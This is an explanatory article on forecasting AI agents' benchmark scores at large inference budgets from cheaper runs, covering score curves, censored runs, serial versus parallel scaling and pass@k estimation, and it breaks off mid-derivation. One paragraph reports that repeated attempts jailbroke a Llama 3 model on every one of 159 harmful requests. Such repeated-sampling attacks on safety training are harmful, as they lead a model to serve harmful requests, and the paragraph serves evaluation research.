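# Forecasting high-budget AI performance from cheap evaluation runs, and choosing the smallest informative budget

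## Why an AI system's score depends on the evaluation budget

Evaluators measure what an AI agent can do by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. Each test sets a budget for how much computing the agent can use per task, and recent systems' scores often keep rising as that budget increases. Because tests with large budgets are slow and expensive, evaluators want to use cheap tests to estimate the score at a much larger budget. They also want to know whether a small budget is large enough for a failure to be evidence that the agent can't do the task. Both problems concern how one model's score changes with its budget, not how good the next model will be.

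### Runs, tokens and limits

An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, plus software that lets it act. The model itself only reads and writes text, in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software, called the scaffold, gives the model a task and some tools, such as a command line. It runs each command the model writes, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent therefore means testing the scaffold and the model together. A better scaffold can raise the score even when the model is unchanged.

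A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, ending when the agent succeeds, gives up or hits a limit. Papers also call it a trial, trajectory or rollout. The same agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so evaluators usually repeat each task several times.

The limits exist because an agent can get stuck and would otherwise keep spending money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes evaluation software called Inspect, which can cap time, messages, turns (calls to the model), tokens and dollars. According to AISI's *Setting Limits*, a run that hits a cap is still scored, nearly always as "incorrect". An agent that was halfway to a right answer when it hit the cap therefore counts the same in the headline figure as one that submitted a wrong answer.

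The inference budget is the most inference compute an agent may use on one run. Each call normally sends the model the conversation so far, so on the hundredth turn the model rereads much of the previous ninety-nine. A budget of 5 million tokens can therefore allow far less work if it caps total tokens, which include this rereading, than if it caps only the tokens the model writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning before an answer, but excludes the tokens of any separate model that does the grading. By this count, the usual 250-turn limit on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, comes to about 16 million tokens. Conversations that long exceed what a model can read at once, so the study's scaffold replaced older turns with a summary whenever the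 running text passed 130,000 tokens.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

### The score curve

Instead of one score at one cap, an evaluator can report the score at every budget up to the cap. McFadyen and colleagues define this curve run by run. Let $s_i$ be the score that run $i$ finally earns. On a pass-or-fail task that is 1 if any answer the agent submitted was correct, and 0 otherwise. Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first earned that score. Then the run's own curve is

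$$S_i(t) = s_i \,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where the symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. A run counts as zero until it first earns its score, and keeps the score from then on. The score curve is the average over all $N$ runs:

$$S_{\text{agg}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} S_i(t).$$

Suppose ten runs each have a cap of 50 million tokens. Six succeed, after 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 3, 7 and 30 million tokens, and the other four reach the cap without succeeding.

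| Budget per run | Runs solved by then | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million tokens | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 1 million | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 10 million | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 50 million | 6 of 10 | 60% |

Every row comes from the same ten runs. The evaluator gets the score at 1 million tokens by looking up which runs had succeeded by that point, without testing again. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, builds its curves the same way, from the first successful step of each recorded episode. Long runs therefore provide the scores at all smaller budgets, but an evaluator with only short runs has to forecast the scores at larger ones.

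An evaluator who had stopped at 1 million tokens would have reported a 30% success rate. That is how often this agent succeeds when it may use 1 million tokens, but it is only a lower bound on how often the agent can succeed at any budget, since each run's curve can step up but never down. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the general rule that a score taken while the curve is still climbing is a lower bound on the model's capability. The independent evaluation group METR (2026) covers the opposite case, where the curve flattens at a fairly low budget and one score at one fixed budget is enough for most purposes.

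An AI system's score at a limited budget is a lower bound on what it can do, so comparing that score with human scores can mislead. On PaperBench, where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, human PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent, but joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that the humans also had four times as long.

"Lower bound" needs some care, because the scoring rule is part of the reason the curve never falls. McFadyen and colleagues rescored the runs in which the agent wasn't told whether its answers were right, counting only the first or the last submission. Solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. A user who takes the agent's last answer can therefore get a worse result with a larger budget.

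*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports both lower and higher scores with a longer budget on a task about estimating redshifts. The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. Agents without background information on the task averaged −0.429 with a short budget and −0.713 with a long one, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. Other agents, which had enough information to use the extra time, improved from −0.605 to −0.380.

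Estimating small-budget scores from long runs also assumes, as METR warns, that the agent would have behaved the same way under a tighter limit. People plan a day's work differently from a week's, and an agent that knows its limit may also plan around it. In the ten-run example, agents told they had 1 million tokens might have hurried and solved four tasks, or cut corners and solved two. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is in practice.

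Measured scores also vary by chance. With ten independent runs and a true success rate of 30%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, so a second batch of ten could easily show two successes or five. The bound applies to the underlying success rate, so a measured score may fall above or below the bound.

### Censored runs

Statisticians call an observation censored when the study ends before the event of interest occurs, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical trial. A run that reaches its budget without success is censored in the same sense, because success would have needed a larger budget, if it was possible at all.

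In the example, four runs are censored at 50 million tokens. A cap of 1 million would have censored seven, including three that succeed by 50 million. The pass-or-fail record at 1 million tokens does not distinguish those three from the other four.

In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) write the recorded length of a response as $\min(T, C)$, where $T$ is the length at which it would have finished naturally and $C$ is the cap. They also record whether the response was correct, wrong or unfinished. As an example, they asked a small model several times for the least odd prime factor of $2019^8 + 1$. One response reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another gave the wrong answer, 353, after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing small primes when it hit the cap of 4,096 tokens. Ordinary scoring gives both the second and third responses zero, although only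 the second finished with a wrong answer. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) applies the same formula to agents, with $T$ as the time to success, measured for example in edit-and-test rounds on a software bug.

Statistical methods for censored data apply to a run that ended early only if something outside the agent stopped it under a rule fixed in advance. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) counts runs that reached a preset step budget as censored but excludes runs that ended because the agent wrote malformed output, since that is the agent's own failure. An evaluator who stops runs because they look hopeless also breaks the requirement for a fixed rule.

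The share of runs that are censored, meaning cut off by the budget, varies widely between tests. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which asks agents to turn their abilities into cheap reusable programs, 21 of 60 runs ended because they had used up their budget of 5 million tokens. The agents ended the other 39 themselves, sometimes for bad reasons. A larger budget would not have helped one agent, which wrongly concluded that a workload of millions of items contained only 49, delivered 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

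McFadyen and colleagues report how many runs exhausted the token budget, which gives a first check on whether the cap mattered. When agents got no feedback on their answers, 34.5% of runs exhausted it on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 5.8% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and none on HealthBench. The software stopped the remaining runs because the agent kept submitting equivalent answers. The percentages include runs that had already found a correct answer, because nothing told the agent to stop, so they don't measure how many unsuccessful runs the cap cut short.

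### One long run or many short ones

An evaluator with a larger budget can make each run longer or start more runs. Making runs longer, called serial scaling, gives the agent more opportunity to explore, notice mistakes and fix them. Starting more runs, called parallel scaling, is usually measured by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent runs solves the task.

Several short runs and one long run can give very different results for the same money. Suppose all ten runs in the example were attempts at one task, and each run, capped at 1 million tokens, had a 30% chance of success. The probability that at least one of the ten succeeds is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. One run of 10 million tokens costs at most the same and succeeds half the time.

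Now suppose the ten runs were on ten different tasks, each typically needing a different number of tokens. The score curve is the same as before, but more runs of 1 million tokens would mostly solve the same three tasks again, and only longer runs would solve the rest.

Real agent tests seem closer to the second case. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues analysed two agent evaluations and found that the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies within a narrow range on a logarithmic scale. They argue that this is why serial scaling differs from parallel scaling. A budget well below the number of tokens a task usually needs will rarely produce a success, however many times the evaluator repeats the run.

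### Where the question came from

When OpenAI announced its o1 model on September 12, 2024, it showed a wide audience that a model's score depends on computing. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, against the computing spent while answering, and accuracy rose steadily along a logarithmic scale of computing. The same post showed the effect of parallel scaling. On the 2024 contest, o1 averaged 74% with one answer per problem, 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers, and 93% by ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function.

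o1 thought for seconds. In his Stanford lecture slides, Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, an OpenAI researcher, traces the growth since: minutes for its successor o3, hours for the company's mathematics-olympiad model, and days or weeks for current scaffolds.

Agents were slower to benefit from larger budgets. They lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from errors, so a larger budget mostly made failed runs longer. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (January 2026) simulated a range of token limits on completed runs and concluded that 5 million tokens offered almost no benefit over 2.5 million for the models it tested. On that evidence, it was reasonable to set a modest cap.

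Two months later AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could make productive use of cyber-test budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. AISI added that evaluators might need ways to estimate long-run performance from shorter, cheaper runs. In mid-2026 it said it was working on such forecasts, which Brown also wants from safety evaluations. It was also working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve at all, has stopped rising with more computing. Interest in this work comes from how expensive full evaluations are. The one that Jorgensen and colleagues describe takes five runs on each of 107 tasks at up to 50 million tokens a run, or at most almost 27 billion tokens.

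One of AISI's two projects forecasts what a model would score with a larger budget. In the ten-run example, the evaluator has three successes and seven censored runs at 1 million tokens, and has to predict from them the scores of 50% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. The other project looks for the minimum informative budget, which is the smallest budget at which an evaluation's result is still meaningful.

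If runs are still succeeding just below the cap, the cap was too small, even if the evaluator can't tell how high the curve would go. A flat curve is harder to interpret because it can still rise at a larger budget. The example's curve is flat at zero at 0.1 million tokens, and it is flat again from 7 million until a sixth run succeeds just before 30 million.

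## Measuring scores across a range of budgets

Any forecast of a high-budget score starts from a curve of scores measured at lower budgets. Before the first run, the evaluator has to decide what counts toward the budget, what happens when a run becomes too long for the model to read at once, whether the agent may answer more than once, whether it learns if an answer was right, and how often to repeat each task. These choices affect the curve, and some can change a score more than a tenfold increase in budget does.

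McFadyen and colleagues held most of these choices fixed while they varied the budget. They tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks: FrontierMath, TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert questions from many academic fields. Each model attempted every task ten times, five with feedback on its answers and five without, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. All runs used the same scaffold.

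They also reused AISI's data from two cybersecurity tests. In one, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which require breaking into a practice system and retrieving a hidden string. In the other, The Last Ones, five models attempted a single simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The models again made five runs per task, always with feedback on whether they had succeeded. The caps ranged from 5 million tokens per run on HLE to 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones.

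### What to count as spending

Many published tests don't limit tokens. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations, for example, usually limit turns instead, to between 50 and 250. To convert such limits to tokens, McFadyen and colleagues checked how many tokens their own runs had used when they reached each limit. Fifty turns took about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns took about 16 million. That is about 34 times as many tokens for five times as many turns, largely because the model has a longer conversation to process at each later turn.

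A count of output tokens excludes that rereading. It suits questions about how much a model must write to solve a task, and McFadyen and colleagues use it to compare the efficiency of different models. They measure budgets in total tokens, which is closer to what the developer's computers have to process.

Neither count includes every cost of an attempt. In a note on capability metrics, METR recommends including all costs, such as the cost of running an experiment when the agent is optimising a function. An agent that trains small models to test its ideas could easily spend more on training than on its own tokens. METR also points out that comparing agents with people requires a common unit, and money is the natural choice.

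Other limits can flatten a curve before the token budget does. McFadyen and colleagues allowed each call to the model 16,000 tokens of reasoning and 90 minutes, and reran any run that hit the time limit. On the benchmarks with tools, their software also stopped any command that took longer than three minutes. An evaluator who doesn't record such limits can't tell whether the model or the software caused a flat curve. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no turn limit.

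### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table shows how much the average score rose in McFadyen and colleagues' tests when the budget increased from a typical published level to the cap. Where published budgets span a range, the starting point is the top of that range. The ± figures show how much the gain varied between models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap | Gain in points |
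|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath gain is less certain than it looks. Each of the twelve tasks is worth 8.3 points, so models solved about one and a half more tasks on average. Newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

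At least 99.5% of HealthBench runs ended before the 10-million-token cap, when the agent had given three or more equivalent answers in a row. HealthBench's small gain therefore doesn't show that 10 million tokens of work on a medical conversation would be useless. McFadyen and colleagues say that a different scaffold or stopping rule might produce larger gains.

All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, according to the paper's test for a plateau. AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

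AISI also reports what looks like a much larger effect on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%, compared with the 1.3 and 0.3 points in the table. The main difference is that AISI starts at 1 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues start at 7.3 million on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, after most of the rise has happened.

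AISI's percentages are probably also relative increases, not percentage points. On HLE, AISI reports an increase of about 22% between 1 million and 5 million tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues found 11.9 points over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million. A score curve never falls, so the increase over part of that range can't exceed the increase over all of it. Models averaged 41.7% on HLE at the cap, so a 22% relative increase ending there is about 7.5 points, which is within the 11.9. If the 25% applied equally to TerminalBench, where models averaged 65.7% at the cap, the increase would be about 13 points, of which only 1.3 came after 7.3 million tokens.

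An evaluator who tested TerminalBench only at budgets between 7 and 10 million tokens would see an almost flat curve, and one who stopped at 1 million would miss most of the rise in scores.

### Letting a run outlast the context window

A model's context window is the most text it can read in one call. When a run outgrows the window, the scaffold can end the run, delete the oldest text, or replace older turns with a summary (compaction). McFadyen and colleagues made compaction available in every run, so their results don't show how much it contributed.

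Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much context handling can matter. In this benchmark, agents play unfamiliar puzzle games and must work out the rules and the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol that used compaction and kept the model's earlier reasoning between calls. According to the technology site Noqta, the official scaffold kept the agent's actions but not the reasoning behind them, and deleted the oldest text once a conversation passed about 175,000 characters. With OpenAI's two changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens per game.

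ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, now tests some models with two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapter, a gain of almost 30 points from changing the software around the model. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes these figures from ARC Prize.

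A larger budget might not have closed that gap, because the better setup can also be cheaper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 62.7% for $26,098 with the standard setup and 98.6% for $17,332 with the adapter. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on games that the model solved with both setups, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Since the adapter both adds compaction and keeps the reasoning, these results don't separate the two effects.

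The same tests show why changing the reasoning setting is a poor substitute for changing the budget. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum effort for roughly half as much. At higher effort it needed fewer actions to finish a game, so it made fewer calls. A plot of score against cost across these settings would slope downward, although no individual run got worse by continuing.

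François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, told The Decoder that different settings for different companies' models were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." Forecasting requires more than clear reporting, because a curve from one setup predicts scores only for that setup.

### Second answers and feedback

Published tests that document their limit on answers per run generally accept one, but McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999. After each answer, the scaffold prompted the agent either to refine it or to try a substantially different approach.

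From the first answer to the best one, scores rose by 17.3 points on HLE, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, 14.2 on HealthBench, 10.4 on TerminalBench and 6.4 on FrontierMath. Most of the gain usually came early. Scores on FrontierMath and HealthBench reached 90% of their total gain by the third answer, while HLE took twelve or thirteen answers.

HealthBench scores rose 14.2 points with extra answers but only 0.3 with extra budget. The answers are short, so several probably fit within the 16,000 tokens of a typical budget. The scoring also differs. The comparison for extra budget averages the responses' marks against a doctor-written rubric, while the one for extra answers counts a response as a success if its mark reaches 0.38, the median. Under that rule, a slightly better second answer can turn a failure into a success while barely changing the average mark.

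Telling the agent whether each answer was right made the largest difference on HLE, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Gains were also somewhat larger with feedback on the other three benchmarks, but the differences in eventual success weren't statistically significant.

Feedback seems to help by keeping the agent searching. Among HLE runs that eventually succeeded, those with feedback took slightly more answers than those without. An agent without feedback may settle on a wrong answer and repeat it until the software stops the run. Knowing the answer is wrong gives the agent a reason to try something else. On TerminalBench, though, gains also came sooner with feedback, with 90% of them arriving by the fifth answer instead of the fourteenth.

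Feedback also lets an agent raise its score by guessing. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from HLE because an agent allowed unlimited answers could try every option. They consider feedback most realistic when a user would have it too, such as when software tests or a proof checker can confirm the result. A hacker knows whether a break-in worked, but a patient asking about symptoms usually can't tell whether the advice is correct. If the forecast concerns users without such a check, the evaluator should use the curve measured without feedback, even though its scores are lower.

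### Repeats and the task-level split

A benchmark average can rise because a model solves new tasks, or because it solves the same tasks more often. An evaluator can tell these apart only by repeating each task. McFadyen and colleagues say a model has unlocked a task if at least two of its runs solve it, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. They then measure

- reach, the share of tasks the model unlocks;
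- reliability, the share of runs that succeed on the tasks it has unlocked;
- efficiency, the number of output tokens it needs to solve them.

Measured this way, reach depends on the number of repeats. Suppose a model solves a certain task in one run out of five on average. The chance of at least two successes in $n$ independent runs is

$$1 - 0.8^n - n \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{\,n-1},$$

which is 26% for five runs and 62% for ten. An evaluator who doubled the repeats would report a greater reach for the same model at the same budget per run. Reach figures are comparable only when they come from the same number of runs.

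McFadyen and colleagues used the split to find out how newer models improve. For each benchmark, they fitted a statistical model relating each measure to a model's release date and a task's difficulty. The table gives the fitted change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty, with their token coefficients converted from a log scale to percentages.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
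|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| HLE | +18.8 | +22.3 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. Newer models unlock harder tasks, which may need more tokens, so the last column could understate their efficiency gains. To check this, McFadyen and colleagues repeated the efficiency analysis on only the tasks that every model had unlocked, and the overall pattern held.

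On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models gained more points for each tenfold increase in tokens once they had started to succeed. Greater efficiency alone would only shift the old curve to the left, so an evaluator could reuse its shape, but greater reach changes the shape. A forecast that used the slope from last year's model would probably be too low on these benchmarks.

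The averages also hide tasks on which models got worse. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so an evaluator can't assume that a new model will solve everything the previous one did.

### Ten short runs for the price of one

Repeats also let an evaluator compare one long run with many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues gave a fixed total budget either to one run or to ten runs in equal shares. They counted the ten as a success if any of them solved the task, which is pass@10. The table shows the average results when the total budget equals each benchmark's full cap, and the total budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

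| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, a tenth of the budget each | Ten runs do better from (total tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

HealthBench and HLE consist of questions that the agent answers without tools, so starting over loses little. The other three benchmarks need extended work in an environment where files and earlier results persist, and a short run may end before that work raises the score. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs did better only when each could use at least 2.3 million tokens.

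Although the total budgets are equal, the ten runs probably used more tokens than the single run on HealthBench and HLE. Most single runs on these benchmarks stopped long before their cap because the agent kept repeating an answer, while ten runs gave it ten new chances. Part of the large gain may therefore come from using budget that the single run left unused. Someone also has to pick out the successful run, which is easy when software tests can check it and hard for medical advice.

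The advantage of ten short runs over one long run shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored higher with one long run. Testing only with repeated short runs would underestimate these models' performance, and would probably underestimate their successors' by more.

### Reading a cheap score off a long run

A long run gives a score for every smaller budget. In the ten-run example, three runs had succeeded by 1 million tokens, a score of 30%. That score is for agents working under a cap of 50 million tokens and stopped at 1 million, so it may not be the best achievable with 1 million tokens.

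Let $s(x \mid b)$ be the average score after spending $x$, for an agent that has been told its budget is $b$. Reading the score off a run with a large budget $B$ gives $s(x \mid B)$. A test designed for the small budget gives $s(x \mid x)$. The best available score at that price is at least as high as either:

$$s^{*}(x) \ge \max\{\, s(x \mid B),\; s(x \mid x) \,\}.$$

A score from a truncated run can therefore be lower than the best score achievable with that budget, but not higher, except by chance. The gap could be large if an agent with plenty of budget explores first and assembles its solution near the end. If the run is cut off halfway, the agent has nothing to submit, though with a smaller budget it might have produced a simpler solution that worked. This is why METR recommends telling agents both their budget and how they will be scored.

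Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* describes the ideal curve as a frontier showing the longest tasks a model can complete at each budget if it uses that budget as well as possible. An evaluator who cuts off long runs gets a curve on or below this frontier. The shortfall is likely to be greatest at small budgets, where the agent's plans fit the limit worst. Such a curve can understate a model's performance at small budgets and exaggerate how much a larger budget helps. In the example, suppose agents would solve four tasks instead of three if they were told they had 1 million tokens. Raising the budget to 50 million would then add 20 points, rather than the 30 that the truncated runs show.

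To learn what someone with a small budget could achieve, the evaluator should tell agents that the budget is small. To forecast a long run from its beginning, the evaluator should instead give agents the large budget and stop them early, so that the short runs start the way long ones do. Plotting scores from small-budget and large-budget agents on one curve mixes the effect of a change in budget with the effect of a change in strategy.

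McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of one run with ten may have the same problem. They reanalysed their long runs rather than making new short ones, and counted only what each run had achieved within its share of the total budget. Ten agents that each knew they had only a tenth of the budget might have done better, particularly on the software tasks, where ten runs had a small advantage.

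## Forecasting from many short attempts

When an evaluator spends a larger budget on more runs of the same length, they can forecast performance on one task by knowing only how likely a single run is to succeed. For a whole benchmark, they also need to know how that probability varies between tasks, and especially how many tasks have a very low one.

### Three benchmarks with the same average

Suppose each run solves a task with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. One run fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and

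$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

For a benchmark of $N$ tasks with success probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, pass@k is the average of the tasks' values:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k.$$

Putting the benchmark's average success rate into the one-task formula usually gives the wrong answer. All three benchmarks in this table have a pass@1 of 10%.

| Success probabilities | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@50 | pass@1,000 |
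|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has $p = 0.1$ | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | 100% |
| A tenth of tasks are certain, the rest impossible | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| $p$ follows a Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution | 10% | 34% | 51% | 73% |

Beta distributions are a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. When those parameters are 0.2 and 1.8, nearly half the tasks have a success probability below 1%, and a few have a high probability.

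For a given pass@1, pass@50 is highest when all tasks are equally difficult and lowest when the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. A pass@1 of 10% is therefore compatible with any pass@50 from 10% to 99.5%. Even two attempts per task help distinguish the three benchmarks. The agent would succeed both times on 1% of tasks if all were equally difficult, 4% under the Beta distribution, and 10% if every task were either certain or impossible.

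These formulas apply only if every run at a task has the same chance of success. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this excludes agents that learn from their earlier failures. The chance of success also depends on the limit for each run, so a pass@k forecast covers only additional runs with the same limit.

### Why the hardest tasks decide the forecast

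Interest in forecasting pass@k grew after Brown, Juravsky and colleagues showed in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) how much repeated attempts could raise it. They drew 10,000 answers per problem from several open models on sets of mathematics and programming problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the very small model Pythia-160M went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts.

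Brown and colleagues found that most of their curves roughly followed

$$\text{pass@}k \approx \exp(a k^b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are negative constants that they fitted separately for each model and benchmark. The formula makes $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ a power law, meaning that it falls by the same factor each time $k$ doubles. When pass@k is high, that quantity is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. Some curves fitted badly, notably on formal mathematical proofs. In the same year, Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, proposed a statistical model in which a measure of failure also follows a power law.

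The power law is surprising because the chance of still failing on any one task after $k$ runs is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this by how $p$ varies between tasks. After $k$ runs, an agent has almost certainly solved the tasks with $p$ well above $1/k$ and has probably not solved those with $p$ well below it. The unsolved share therefore depends on the share of tasks with $p$ below roughly $1/k$.

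In mathematical terms, suppose the density of tasks near $p=0$ is $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$, for some positive constants $c$ and $\alpha$. For large $k$, $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$ for the small values of $p$ that matter, so

$$1-\text{pass@}k \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,c\,p^{\alpha-1}\,dp = c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma(\alpha)$ is a constant that depends only on $\alpha$. In the Beta example $\alpha$ is 0.2, so ten times as many runs leave about 63% of the previously unsolved tasks unsolved. Halving the unsolved share takes about 32 times as many runs.

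Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in $k$ appears only when the distribution of tasks has this shape near zero. They also tested the explanation on 128 MATH problems and on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had used to try to jailbreak models (get past their safety training). In both sets, the failure rate on individual tasks fell exponentially. The average failure rate usually followed a power law, but for one Llama 3 model it fell faster than any power law would predict. Attackers had jailbroken that model on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

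After $n$ runs per task, any further rise in pass@k must come from tasks that the agent hasn't yet solved. In the Beta example, 58% of tasks have no success after 20 runs, and 43% still have none after 100.

A score of 0 out of 20 on such a task barely constrains pass@100. A 95% upper confidence limit for $p$ solves $(1-p)^{20}=0.05$, which gives about 14%. If $p$ were that high, 100 runs would almost certainly include a success, so the score is consistent with a pass@100 anywhere from 0 to nearly 100%. To conclude with the same confidence that pass@100 is below 10% on that task, the evaluator would need about 2,840 failures in a row.

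Some tasks in this group may also be broken. Brown and colleagues found that the official answer was wrong for one grade-school mathematics problem that Llama-3-70B-Instruct had apparently failed 10,000 times.

### Estimates within the recorded runs

If the evaluator has made at least $k$ runs per task, no forecast is needed. For a task with $s$ successes in $n$ runs, the standard estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad k\le n.$$

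This is the chance that $k$ of the recorded runs, picked at random, include a success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses this interpretation to derive the estimate's variance. With 2 successes in 20 runs, the estimate of pass@5 is 44.7%. The simpler method of putting the observed 10% success rate into $1-(1-p)^5$ gives 41.0%. Its estimates are too low on average whenever $k$ is above 1.

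The standard estimate of pass@k is right on average, but it becomes noisier as $k$ approaches $n$. For one task with $p=0.1$ and 20 runs, the standard error is 7 percentage points for pass@1 and 33 for pass@20. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, but the formula still can't estimate pass@k for $k>n$.

### Fitting a curve or fitting the tasks

The simplest way to forecast pass@k for $k > n$ is to estimate it for each $k$ up to $n$, fit a smooth curve to the estimates and extend the curve. Kazdan and colleagues criticise the usual version, which fits a straight line to $\log(\text{pass@}k)$ against $\log k$. The fit treats the estimates as independent and equally precise, although they all come from the same runs and are noisier at larger $k$. The line can also predict a pass@k above 100%, and in their tests it often did.

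They also warn that a power law may not appear until $k$ is large. Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible and the success probabilities of the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The unsolved share is 55% after one run and 18% after ten. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes predicts that 2% of tasks will be unsolved after 1,000 runs. The true share is 10%, because the impossible tasks had little effect on the early part of the curve.

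The alternative is to fit a distribution of task difficulty and calculate the curve from it. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by binning tasks by measured success rate. On synthetic data, their estimate of the power law's exponent had about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit. However, Kazdan and colleagues found that binning put too much weight on very hard tasks, so it underestimated pass@k at large $k$.

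Their own method, a beta-binomial fit, uses the success counts directly. It treats the tasks' success probabilities as draws from a Beta distribution with unknown parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Under that model, the probability of $s$ successes in $n$ runs on a task is

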